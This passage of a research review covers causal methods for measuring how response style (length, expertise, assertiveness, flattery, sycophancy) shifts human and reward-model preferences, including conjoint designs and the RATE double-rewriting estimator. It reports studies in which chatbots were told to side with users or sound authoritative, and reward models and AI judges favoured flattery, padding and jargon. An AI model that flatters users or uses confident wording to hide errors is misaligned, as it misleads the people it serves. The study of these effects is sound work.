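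Qwen3-8B then acted as the judge. It saw a styled reply next to a neutral one and had to decide which was more expert, more helpful, and so on for all twelve styles. A win rate of 50% means that the instruction made no difference on average. The researchers also compared word counts. Averaged over the three models, the side effects included these:

| Style requested | Compared on | How often the styled reply won |
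|---|---|---|
| Efficient | Length | 20.9% |
| Concise | Helpfulness | 23.2% |
| Concise | Expertise | 25.6% |
| Impartial | Empathy | 40.1% |
| Expert | Efficiency | 66.0% |
| Outgoing | Length | 71.5% |
| Engaging | Length | 74.6% |

Asking for detailed or expert replies also made them longer, with win rates on length typically above 70%, while asking for concise replies made them shorter. An experiment that randomised the instruction "be expert" would therefore also test the effect of length. The effects weren't always symmetric, since asking for an expert reply made it seem more efficient, but asking for an efficient one made it seem less expert.

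Asking for two styles in the same prompt didn't give separate control of them. When the researchers asked Llama for concise replies, the replies beat neutral ones on conciseness 81% of the time but on expertise only 28% of the time. When they asked for replies that were both concise and expert, the figures were 48% and 71%. Asking for expert replies alone gave the same figures, so adding "concise" had no visible effect. The researchers also tried steering, which changes the model's internal activations directly, but this lowered the win rate on conciseness further, to 37%. Some pairs of styles were easier to combine. Asking Qwen to be efficient as well as polite made its replies seem more efficient and more polite.

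These figures probably overstate the problem for a careful experiment. "Please be concise" is vague, and a researcher could instead specify a word count or list the facts to keep. Two of the three models were small, and GPT-5-mini had only weak side effects on requests for help. The judge was also a small language model, which may rate longer responses as more expert. If so, some of the apparent loss of expertise comes from how the judge scores length, and human readers might not notice it.

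Some side effects of changing an attribute are part of that attribute's effect, rather than flaws in the experiment. A change in length can distort the estimated effect of expertise. But if a concise reply seems less helpful because it is concise, adjusting for helpfulness would remove part of the effect of conciseness, just as adjusting for length removed part of the effect of detail. Fong and Grimmer similarly advise researchers not to control for a negative advert's unpleasant tone, because the tone follows from the advert being negative.

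### Adjusting for the rest of the text

Researchers can measure and control for an off-target change if they can name it. Fong and Grimmer note that texts have an advantage here over most observational data, because every possible confounder is in the text. They recommend starting with attributes that are common in the texts and likely to affect readers.

We cannot account for changes that nobody has thought of by controlling for an embedding of the whole text, like those that Movva and colleagues used, because a good embedding also encodes whether the text has the attribute under study. Once we control for the embedding, there are no comparable texts with and without the attribute, so the positivity condition fails.

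Tierney and colleagues tested two methods that use language models to learn what to control for. They selected texts from their humility experiment so that respectful texts were more likely to be humble, and adjusted the ratings to favour respectful texts. They knew the true effect of humility from the matched edits. Both methods estimated it wrongly, but a much simpler method, which reweighted the texts using only the words they contained, was usually close.

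Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, try to keep the useful part of the representation and leave out the part that gives away the attribute. Their method has four steps:

1. Have an open-weight language model write the texts, or repeat existing texts word for word, with its randomness turned off.
2. Record the model's internal representation of each text. For the version of Llama 3 they used, this is a list of 4,096 numbers.
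3. Train a neural network to compress this list into a shorter summary that predicts readers' ratings, with separate predictions for texts with and without the attribute. Don't train the summary to predict the attribute itself.
4. Estimate how likely each text is to have the attribute given its summary, and combine this with the predicted ratings to estimate the average effect.

The third step matters most because the summary keeps other features that affect ratings, such as a candidate's education, but does not need to keep information that matters only because it reveals the attribute. The method can also be used on existing texts, including answers from closed chatbots, because an open model can repeat them. *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025) extends the method to images, where researchers can check by eye how faithful the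 reproduction is.

The method assumes separability, which means that we can change the attribute without changing the other features that matter. In "He is a doctor", we can change the pronoun and keep the profession. But in "Mr. Zhou said he would pay", changing the title to "Mrs." forces us to change the pronoun "he" as well.

In simulations with 4,000 generated biographies of politicians, Imai and Nakamura's estimates had little bias when separability held, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time. When the attribute and the confounder were two overlapping topics, their method and every other method they tried did poorly.

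They then applied it to real ratings of congressional candidates' biographies on a scale from 0 to 100. Military experience raised the rating by 4.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 8.6). The two methods that had failed in Tierney and colleagues' test gave −4.3 and +45.7. An effect of almost half the scale is hard to believe, so the new estimate is the most plausible of the three. But nobody knows the true effect, and the coding was rough, because a biography counted as military only if it contained "military", "veteran" or "army", which could leave out a naval officer.

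Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) propose a different solution in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*. They strengthen a chosen feature inside a language model while it writes, then compute an embedding of each text. They subtract the part of each number in the embedding that the attribute predicts, and control for what is left.

Subtracting each group's average embedding restores overlap, but the estimate can still include the effects of off-target changes. Suppose strengthening the attribute also adds 30 words to every text. The subtraction removes this difference from the controls, so the analysis can't adjust for it. In a linear regression, the remaining controls are uncorrelated with the attribute, so including them gives the same estimate as using no controls. In simulations, the method had much less bias than controlling for full embeddings. But Feldman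 and colleagues generated the simulated outcomes from the embeddings after the subtraction, so the simulations don't test cases where the removed difference affects the outcome.

All these methods start with an attribute the researcher has chosen. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026) instead describes a way to search for the feature of a text with the largest effect. In its example, a lecturer wants a course description that attracts more students. The lecturer can't change the subject of the course, so the search covers only the style of the description. Someone still has to read the high- and low-scoring texts to work out what the feature is. For AI responses, the method could suggest attributes to test in a conjoint experiment.

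### Checking the texts

Adjustment works better when there is less to adjust for, so it makes sense to check the texts before showing them to hundreds of people. In a blind manipulation check, people rate each text on the attribute without knowing which version it is meant to be, which tests whether the intended change happened. Tierney and colleagues had their evaluators rate humility from 0 to 100, and the ratings showed which edits had moved it in the wrong direction. The evaluators learned about humility only after giving their main ratings, and then checked a different set of texts. If they had known about it earlier, they might have paid more attention to humility than ordinary readers do.

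Researchers should also compare the versions on attributes that weren't supposed to change. For AI responses, these include word count, the number of separate claims, factual errors, sources and formatting. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Outcomes* (2026) describes a way to look for changes that aren't on the list, using a learned score for how an intervention altered a set of texts. In one test, the intervention changed both formality and punctuation. Texts with both changes scored highest, and texts with neither scored lowest.

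Using several texts per condition reduces the influence of quirks in any one text. Suppose these quirks typically shift a text's chance of being chosen by 10 points in either direction. With one text per condition, they give the comparison a standard error of about 14 points, however many people take part. With 50 texts per condition, this falls to 2 points. Fong and Grimmer recommend using many texts, and did so to study how information about past American commitments affects support for protesters in Hong Kong. Having many texts also lets researchers measure other attributes afterwards and adjust for them. But a difference that occurs in every text, such as formal versions always being longer, doesn't average out.

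Some rewrites will fail, and researchers should report how many and for which prompts. Dropping only the failed versions would make the groups incomparable, as with the medical questions earlier. Researchers can instead keep every text and compare answers by the instruction used to produce them, which gives the effect of the instruction. Suppose the instruction raises the share of formal answers from 10% to 80% and the chance of being chosen by 7 percentage points. Dividing 7 by 0.7 gives an effect of 10 points for the answers that the instruction made formal. This estimate is valid only if the instruction affects readers through formality alone. If the instruction also adds sources, their effect is divided by 0.7 too and wrongly attributed to formality.

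Readers can also disagree about whether a text has the attribute. Imai and Nakamura estimate the effect of a perceived attribute with a similar calculation, replacing the instruction with the attribute's actual presence in the text. To check separability, they suggest having a person or a language model change only the attribute, collecting new ratings, and seeing whether the estimated effect stays about the same. This is expensive because it requires a second round of readers.

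Finally, researchers should publish the texts and the prompts that produced them. The same prompt can produce different texts after a model update, and others may spot an off-target change that the original team missed. Brauner's platform exports both along with the responses.

### Attributes that can't be separated

Adding detail to an answer also adds words, unless the writer removes something else or writes more tersely, and those are changes too. Fong and Grimmer say that when one attribute always comes with another, researchers can either measure the second and adjust for it or treat it as part of the first. For detail, the most informative design may be to compare three versions of an answer: the original, one with 40 extra words of detail, and one with 40 extra words of padding.

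With the weights from the earlier example, the detailed version would gain 2.0 points and the padded one 1.2. The experiment would therefore measure both the effect of adding detail (2.0) and the effect of replacing padding with detail (0.8).

Other pairs of attributes are nearly identical. Removing every caveat from an answer makes it sound more confident, and it is hard to see how a writer could avoid that. A researcher who listed hedging and confidence as separate attributes would be asking writers to do the impossible by changing one and keeping the other fixed.

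Whether two attributes can be separated may also depend on the prompt. A one-word answer to "What is the capital of Peru?" can be complete, but a one-word comparison of five mortgage offers can't, so an experiment that varies completeness and length independently can't use the mortgage prompt.

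## What have experiments that manipulate responses found?

In some experiments, people read responses that researchers have altered. In others, they read only a description of a chatbot, such as "100% accurate, easy to understand, 5 yuan a month".

Two of the experiments with actual responses date from 2023 and used language models that made far more mistakes than current ones. Those models' error rates are out of date, but the experiments' findings about readers may still hold.

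### Confident wording and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to sound authoritative, sound cautious, use complex language or use simple language. A fifth set of outputs was written without any such instruction. One group of crowd workers marked errors in the 1,500 outputs, another rated their overall quality, and a third rated how assertive and complex they were.

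The instructions might also have changed how many mistakes the models made, so the researchers checked a subset of 300 outputs themselves:

| Hidden instruction | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers found the fewest errors in the authoritative outputs, even though the researchers found the most errors there. The workers missed errors despite being told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They also rated authoritative outputs slightly higher in quality than outputs generated with no instruction, and rated cautious outputs lowest.

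Judging by the percentages, the researchers checked only about 50 or 60 outputs per row, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance. The main result is better supported. The gap between crowd workers and researchers grew from 5 points for cautious outputs to 22 for authoritative ones, an increase of a little over two standard errors. But the researchers knew what they were testing, and they don't consider their own ratings strictly unbiased.

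Asking for caution also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. The main analysis excludes refusals, so the remaining cautious outputs may answer easier prompts. Hosking and colleagues report that including refusals doesn't change their conclusions much. The cautious outputs were also shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

### Length against correctness

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write twelve versions of the answer to each of 40 general questions, and edited those that didn't follow the instructions. Each version was about 50 or 100 words long and contained either no errors, one minor factual error, about three minor ones, about three major ones, spelling mistakes, or grammatical mistakes. Some major errors were blatant, as in an answer about stress that recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

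A group of 377 crowd workers made 5,280 comparisons, covering every pair of versions in both orders. The paper's "experts", 20 people with a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged 200 of these comparisons.

The results are Elo ratings, as in chess. Like the Bradley-Terry model, they turn a difference between two ratings into a predicted win rate:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

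Among crowd workers, the long answer with major errors had a rating of 1025 and the short correct answer had 970. Counting a tie as half a win, the formula predicts that crowd workers would prefer the long, wrong answer 58% of the time and experts would prefer it 31% of the time.

Because the twelve versions combine both lengths with all six kinds of content, we can also use the ratings to estimate uniform AMCEs, with the rival drawn at random from the same versions:

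| Change | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words instead of 50 | +13 points | +19 points |
| No errors instead of several major factual errors | +7 points | +29 points |
| No errors instead of grammatical mistakes | +9 points | +14 points |

For crowd workers, doubling the length mattered about twice as much as removing the major errors, while experts cared more about the errors. The estimates for experts are rough, with standard errors of about 5 points for length and 9 for major errors, so we shouldn't conclude that experts like length more than crowd workers do. By another measure in the paper, experts were the judges least biased towards longer text.

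The main weakness is that GPT-4 wrote each version separately. The wrong answer about stress gives different advice throughout, rather than the correct answer's advice with errors added. The 100-word answers also have more content than the 50-word ones, so the 13 points include the value of that extra content.

### Words that language models overuse

Language models use words such as "intricate" and "nuanced" far more often than people do. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) tested whether people's choices could have taught models to do this. The paper first compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, from before and after training that included human preferences. The later version used "nuanced" more than 80 times as often.

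They then had the later version write hundreds of abstracts from the same summary notes, and scored each by how many of these favoured words it contained. For 30 sets of notes, they paired a high-scoring abstract with a low-scoring one of about the same length (105 and 104 words on average). They recruited 400 people from countries in Africa, Asia and elsewhere where English is widely used, because AI companies often hire annotators there. They excluded 47% of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, which left 4,039 choices.

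People chose the abstract with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward call this highly significant, but their main test treats every choice as independent. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between abstracts, but its significance test compares 52.4% with zero when it should compare it with 50%. That model implies a standard error of 1.6 points, so the result is only about 1.5 standard errors from an even split. The study suggests a slight preference at most.

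The preference reversed for some words. When the high-scoring abstract contained "nuanced", people chose it only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Perhaps people now see the word as a sign of AI writing, but the researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards. They also selected the abstracts from random samples rather than editing one word at a time, so the abstracts in a pair may also differ in sentence structure or how well they explain the research.

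In *Chatbots language design*, Chaves, Egbert and colleagues (2021) rewrote answers to tourists' questions in a different register (the kind of language people expect in a particular situation) while keeping the information similar. Participants compared the two versions for appropriateness, credibility and user experience. The language of an answer predicted their preferences better than who the participant was or who had written the answer. But changing the register alters many grammatical features at once, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered to readers.

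### Answers that side with the user

Researchers have studied sycophancy with more people and better designs. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on personal conflicts. In the first, 804 people imagined they had written a Reddit post about a conflict in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read either a GPT-4o response that took the poster's side or a rewritten version that agreed with the Reddit users. Each response came in a neutral and a friendly style.

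In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Hidden instructions told the chatbot to treat the person's actions as justified or as unjustified. People preferred the chatbot that sided with them in both experiments:

| Effect of siding with the user, on a seven-point scale | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.46 |
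| Willingness to use the chatbot again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

The friendly style narrowed the difference in willingness to return by about 0.57 points, which was only just significant. This suggests that how a chatbot disagrees matters as well as whether it disagrees. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Science*, covers three experiments with 2,405 people.

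The second experiment compared a chatbot that took the person's side with one that had to find them in the wrong. It had no neutral chatbot, so we can't tell how much of the difference arose because people liked agreement and how much because they disliked criticism.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) randomly assigned 200 people to discuss topics such as the four-day week with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy before agreement, an ordinary one with no special instructions, and two told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy-first version 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The sycophantic versions got about the same ratings as the ordinary one.

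People seem to have penalized disagreement rather than rewarded extra flattery, but the ordinary version was already quite sycophantic. On one benchmark, it agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the accuracy-first version and 89.5% for the strongly sycophantic one. With about 50 people per version, the study may also have been too small to detect a difference of a quarter of a point.

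Sycophancy had a clearer advantage when people chose directly between chatbots. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot got 54.6% of the choices, and the other two got about 25% and 20%, judging by the reported test statistic. People who picked the sycophantic chatbot tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. This kind of choice is still mostly hypothetical. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes a stricter measure, in which a randomly selected 1% of participants later talk to the kind of chatbot they chose.

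All these experiments treat sycophancy as a single attribute, although an instruction to be sycophantic changes several things. Naveed and Fain say that they can't separate agreement from warmth and tone. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) asked people to rate chatbots on three components. Trust rose with excitement (correlations of about 0.25), fell with obsequiousness (−0.26 to −0.34), and had almost no relationship with uncritical agreement. These are only associations, because nobody randomised the components, but they suggest that some of the apparent appeal of agreement could come from the enthusiasm that accompanies it.

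### Choosing between described chatbots

Health researchers have run choice experiments in which people compare chatbots by their features. *Women’s Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women’s Health* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 957 women at a hospital in Hebei, China. Each woman repeatedly chose one of two imaginary chatbots, or neither, based on six attributes.

The coefficients are on the same logistic scale as Bradley-Terry scores, so we can convert them into the share of women who would pick the better of two otherwise identical chatbots:

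| Better level | Worse level | Coefficient | Share picking the better chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% accurate | 60% accurate | 0.940 | 72% |
| Very easy to understand | Harder to understand | 0.907 | 71% |
| Very practical information | Very impractical information | 1.085 | 75% |
| Free | 20 yuan a month | 1.9 | 87% |

The last row corrects the share of total importance that Wang and colleagues attribute to cost. They report 2.5% because they use the coefficient for a one-yuan change in price (0.095) but the full range of every other attribute. Over the full range of prices, cost accounts for about 34% and becomes the most important attribute, while accuracy's share falls from 24% to 17%.

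The effect of accuracy was also uneven. Raising it from 60% to 70% increased the coefficient by 0.561, from 70% to 90% by only 0.076, and from 90% to 100% by 0.303. The women may have been reacting to a low number and to a promise of perfect accuracy more than to the number of mistakes they would encounter. "Very practical" is already a favourable judgment, so a developer can't use its large coefficient to decide what to write.

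*Patient-Centered Communication Preferences in AI-Powered Mental Health Chatbots* (Angermayr, Neuendorf and Scherr, 2026) combined two methods. In the first study, which used best-worst scaling, 414 Americans saw communication features four at a time and picked the most and least important for getting mental-health advice, whether from a chatbot, an online community or a clinician. A feature's score is the share of its appearances in which people picked it as most important, minus the share in which they picked it as least important. Clear explanations of medical information scored +0.46, empathy −0.04 and length of response −0.26.

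In the second study, 268 people chose between chatbots described by six features. Reflective listening (coefficient 1.26) and assessing several symptoms (1.25) had the largest effects. A typical respondent would choose a chatbot with reflective listening over an otherwise identical one without it 78% of the time. The same respondent would choose a chatbot that gives a detailed explanation over one that gives a brief overview 70% of the time (coefficient 0.83).

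Best-worst scaling measures how important a feature is to people, not whether they want more or less of it, so the low score for length doesn't mean that they want short answers. The same kinds of people favoured detailed explanations, which are usually longer. The second study also didn't define its features, so each respondent had to imagine what "reflective listening" from a chatbot would be like, and some might find it irritating in practice.

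### The nearest thing to a full conjoint

None of these experiments is a full conjoint that independently varies several attributes in the text of complete assistant responses. The choice experiments vary enough attributes but don't show participants any responses. Wu and Aji come closest because they cross length with six kinds of content in real answers. But an answer in their experiment can't have both factual and grammatical errors, and they didn't vary format, sources or hedging. The imagined-conflict experiment by Cheng and colleagues also crosses two attributes, but it uses only 16 texts about four conflicts.

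### Comparison with existing preference data

For most attributes, the experiments and the observational studies point in the same direction, but their sizes are rarely on the same scale:

| Attribute | Observational evidence | Experiments with displayed responses | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | In PRISM, a standard deviation of length went with 5.56 more rating points, or 1.84 when one model wrote both answers | 100 words instead of 50 added 13 points to the chance of winning among crowd workers (Wu and Aji) | Agree on direction; in both, longer answers may also say more |
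| Assertiveness | Correlation of 0.68 with rated quality (Hosking and colleagues) | An instruction to be authoritative raised quality slightly, and one to be cautious lowered it (Hosking and colleagues) | Agree on direction |
| Agreement with the user | One of the strongest predictors in Sharma and colleagues' regression | Siding with the user raised rated quality by about half a point out of seven (Cheng and colleagues), but extra sycophancy added nothing detectable (Naveed and Fain) | Agree that siding with users beats opposing them; unclear beyond that |
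| Correctness | A top predictor in Li and colleagues' SHAP ranking, but factual errors had a low weight in quality ratings (Hosking and colleagues) | Removing major errors added 7 points among crowd workers and 29 among experts (Wu and Aji) | Mixed in both; depends on the reader |
| Vocabulary | In the training pairs studied by Bharadwaj and colleagues, responses with jargon won 54.4% of the time when only one had it | Abstracts with more overused words won 52.4% of the time (Juzek and Ward) | Can't be compared, because the words and texts differ |

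Correctness is the clearest example of how findings depend on the method. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they want from AI. The women in Hebei also gave accuracy a large weight when a table listed each chatbot's accuracy. But the crowd workers hardly penalised major factual errors in the answers they read.

People could still care about accuracy as much as they say and simply fail to notice the errors. Suppose readers choose a correct answer over a wrong one 90% of the time if they spot the errors, and otherwise choose at random. If they spot the errors in a quarter of cases, the correct answer wins

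$$0.25 \times 90\% + 0.75 \times 50\% = 60\%$$

of the time. If they spot them in 80% of cases, it wins 82%. These are close to the win rates implied by Wu and Aji's ratings for the 100-word answers, which are 59% for crowd workers and 83% for experts. So the two groups could value correctness equally and differ only in how often they notice errors. Other combinations of values and detection rates would fit too.

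Wu and Aji also asked crowd workers to judge accuracy separately from helpfulness and language. Short correct answers got an accuracy rating of 963, and short answers with several major errors got 955, which predicts that workers would choose each about equally often. Workers who noticed the errors but cared more about other things should still have favored the correct answers when judging accuracy, so this result supports the explanation that they missed the errors. Rushing may have contributed, since the site made workers wait only 20 seconds before submitting a choice.

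Some SHAP studies may have ranked correctness highly because a researcher or a strong language model scored it. Such a score reflects errors that voters may have missed, but it can still predict their votes because correct answers tend to have other attributes that voters prefer, such as completeness.

As Hosking and colleagues note, the observational correlation for assertiveness could arise because readers call a text assertive when they think it is good, rather than the reverse. They found a similar halo effect with errors. As an attention check, they sometimes showed an output that a model had written for a different prompt. Crowd workers marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false. The hidden instructions avoid this problem because they set the tone before anyone judges the text.

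The results for sycophancy are hard to compare because the gap in sycophancy between responses varies across studies. In ordinary preference data, one response may agree with the user only a little more than the other. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that defended the user with one that condemned them. This larger contrast makes an effect easier to detect, but it doesn't show how much people would prefer a slightly more agreeable answer.

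People can also prefer one attribute in descriptions of responses and the opposite in the responses themselves. The women in Hebei preferred chatbots described as very easy to understand, but Hosking and colleagues found that an instruction to use complex language slightly raised quality ratings for real outputs. The two groups differ in many ways, and patients seeking medical information have more reason to want plain language than crowd workers rating product descriptions. Readers may also want to understand an answer but take difficult words as a sign of expertise. An experiment could test this by showing the same people both the descriptions and the answers.

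## What do attribute effects reveal about a reward model's objective?

A reward model can score both the padded and the short version of an answer without the first score affecting the second, so researchers observe both potential outcomes. A person who has read the padded version can't then judge the short one as if they had never seen the other, and human judges also get tired. Researchers can afford many of these comparisons, since Reber and colleagues paid only about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. The hard part is still producing a response that differs from the original in only one attribute.

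Such an experiment measures the objective that training will push an assistant towards, which may not be what the annotators wanted. The reward model may have learned to reward an attribute that only accompanied what the annotators liked. It may also have kept a bias from the language model it was trained from, as Christian and colleagues found. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examines how biases vary with the starting model by testing three reward models that share a training pipeline but start from different language models. A reward model also has to score responses unlike any that the annotators judged, including those an assistant learns to write because they score well.

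### Rewriting a response twice

Reber and colleagues' method is called RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator). It improves on a naive comparison, which labels existing responses as having an attribute ($W=1$) or not ($W=0$) and subtracts one average score from the other:

$$\hat\tau_{\text{naive}} = \text{mean}(R \mid W=1) - \text{mean}(R \mid W=0)$$

If the long answers in the sample are also better written, this difference includes the value of good writing.

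A better approach is to tell a language model to flip the attribute in each response and change nothing else, then compare the response with its rewrite. This keeps the topic the same, but language models tidy up what they rewrite. GPT-4o, for example, corrects typos without being asked, so the comparison also includes the effect of those corrections.

RATE adds another rewrite, which flips the attribute back, and compares the two rewrites with each other. Both have clean spelling, so spelling can't explain a difference in their scores. Write $\text{Re}(y, w)$ for a rewrite of response $y$ that sets the attribute to $w$. The estimated effect for one response is

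$$\delta = \begin{cases} R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\text{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } y \text{ has the attribute} \\ R(\text{Re}(y,1)) - R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)) & \text{if it doesn't} \end{cases}$$

The average over all responses estimates the attribute's average effect. Separate averages for the responses that had the attribute and those that lacked it can differ, because the effect depends on which responses we change.

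Two film reviews from the paper show how the three estimates differ. The attribute is whether a review starts with a vowel, which shouldn't affect its score. The researchers put typos into 30% of the words, but only in reviews that start with a vowel:

| Original review | Original score | Score of rewrite | Score of rewritten rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
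| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

The naive estimate is $-7.6 - (-5.2) = -2.4$. Comparing each original with its rewrite gives −2.0 for the first review and 0 for the second, an average of −1.0. RATE gives 0 and −0.1, an average of −0.05.

Single rewriting removed only part of the bias. To see how much it removes in general, suppose half of the originals have the attribute, and poor writing lowers their average score by $b$ relative to the other half. Suppose also that every rewrite is equally well written. The naive estimate is then off by $b$, the single-rewrite estimate by $b/2$, and the RATE estimate by nothing.

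### What RATE assumes

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is right on average under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's off-target changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Fixing typos in every text is harmless, but adding a source only when making a text more formal is not. The second is that the score is a sum of two parts:

$$R = f(W, Z) + g(\xi)$$

Here $Z$ stands for everything the rewriter leaves unchanged and $\xi$ for everything it might change by accident. Under the first assumption, $\xi$ has the same distribution in both rewrites, so $g(\xi)$ cancels on average.

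Some of the paper's sample rewrites seem to break the first assumption. The researchers asked GPT-4o to change the sentiment of replies from HH-RLHF. One reply listed what a criminal justice degree is "able to" do, and the negative version changed this to "unable to". The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 when the second rewrite restored the positive meaning. The negative version is also less accurate, so the reward model may have been responding to accuracy. Double rewriting can't remove this error because it occurs in only one direction.

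If the second assumption fails, the estimate applies only to tidy text. Suppose a reward model penalises typos more heavily in formal answers than in casual ones. RATE will then estimate the effect of formality in answers without typos, which may be wrong for text written by a chatbot's users but about right for the chatbot's own answers.

The samples also include eight Reddit answers that GPT-4o made longer or shorter and then changed back. Averaging their published scores gives:

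| Original answers | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four short answers | 0.109 | 0.138 (longer) | 0.134 (short again) |
| Four long answers | 0.123 | 0.114 (shorter) | 0.114 (long again) |

The naive estimate of the effect of length is 0.014, the single-rewrite estimate is 0.019, and RATE's is 0.002. Lengthening the short answers raised their scores by 0.029, but shortening them again lowered the scores by only 0.004. Most of the gain must have come from something other than length, such as better writing. For example, one of the originals begins in lower case, but its rewrites don't. The long answers' scores fell by 0.009 when GPT-4o shortened them and didn't recover when it lengthened them again, perhaps because it couldn't restore details it had cut. Eight answers are far too few to estimate the effect of length, but they show how the three methods differ.

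### Naive and RATE estimates compared

In the full typo experiment, the researchers gradually raised the share of misspelt words in reviews that start with a vowel. The naive and single-rewrite estimates became more and more negative, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero.

They also used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model, because its output should depend on how positive a review is, not how long it is. They resampled about 9,000 reviews so that the share of long reviews rose from 50% to 100% among positive reviews and fell from 50% to zero among negative ones. The naive estimate of length's effect followed this correlation closely. The single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly below zero, and the RATE estimate hardly moved. In a third test, they made helpful responses increasingly likely to be complex. The naive estimate of helpfulness's effect rose, although the reward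 model hadn't changed, while the RATE estimate stayed much closer to constant.

With real reward models and unaltered datasets, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. The company NCSOFT built one of these models to try to correct several biases of an earlier model, including a bias towards length. RATE's estimates suggest that the newer model reduced the length bias less than the naive estimates imply, and that it may have started to penalise complexity.

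Reber and colleagues conclude that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the average effect of length could be small if a reward for extra detail and a penalty for padding partly cancel out.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used rewriting to test explanations of individual scores. A language model reads two responses and proposes behaviours that might explain why one scored higher. The researchers then add each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and remove it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score. Requiring both results guards against a rewriter that improves every response it edits, since its removals would tend not to lower the score.

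Only 35–38% of GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests, depending on the reward model. Smaller language models trained on the test results reached 38–48%. So even a plausible explanation of why two responses scored differently, written after looking at both, is more likely than not to fail at least one test.

### People and reward models on the same pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE's double rewriting to make the pairs they showed to people and models. The five attributes were padding, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Three people judged each pair. The models were four reward models trained on the same public collection of preferences and three language models acting as judges.

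The reward models favoured the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the padded version 60.1% of the time. They disagreed with the majority of the three people on 39.4% of pairs overall. The disagreement rate was about 13% for list formatting, 41% for flattery, and more than half for jargon and vagueness.

Some of this disagreement would occur even with a perfect reward model. Suppose that 60% of people prefer one response in every pair. A panel of three will pick the less popular response 35% of the time by chance, so a model that always sided with most people would still disagree with 35% of the panels. The results for jargon and vagueness are harder to explain this way, because chance shouldn't raise disagreement much above 50%, and because the models also favoured both attributes far more often than people did.

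The flattery result shows why it helps to look at more than one measure. People chose the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models favoured it at a similar rate, but often in different pairs. Language models acting as judges favoured it about 75–85% of the time. A developer who labels preference data with such judges could therefore add a preference for flattery that the human raters didn't have.

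### Dividing a score among the model's parts

Researchers can also examine a reward model's internals to find which parts produce the score. A typical reward model computes the score by multiplying its final internal state by a fixed set of weights. That state is a sum of contributions from the model's layers, so the score splits exactly into one number per component. Like SHAP, this method divides up the whole score, but it doesn't show what would happen if a component behaved differently.

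Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared this attribution with activation patching, which runs the reward model on the preferred response, replaces one component's output with its output for the rejected response, and records how much the score changes. If attribution showed causal importance, the two methods would rank the components similarly.

Components with larger attributions did not tend to change the reward more when replaced. The average rank correlation between attribution and replacement effect was −0.256 for a Skywork reward model and −0.027 for another called ArmoRM. In one comparison about helpfulness, the Skywork component with the largest attribution, 5.60 points of reward, was in the last layer, but replacing late components like it had almost no effect. Replacing a component in the first layer changed the score by 30.31 points.

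Part of this gap arises because attribution counts only what a component adds directly to the final state, whereas a change in the first layer alters everything computed afterwards. Nadaf also suggests that other parts of the model can compensate when a late component changes. The evidence is limited to one pair of responses for each of three qualities in each model, and the 64 components aren't response attributes. But it shows that an exact breakdown of a score can fail to predict the effect of an intervention, even with complete access to the model.

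### Three measurements

To work out why a reward model favours an attribute, we can measure:

1. **The effect on people.** Show people pairs that differ in the attribute and see how often they choose the version that has it.
2. **The association in the training data.** Take the pairs in which only one response has the attribute and see how often that response won.
3. **The effect on the reward model.** Score the same pairs that people saw and see how much the attribute raises the score.

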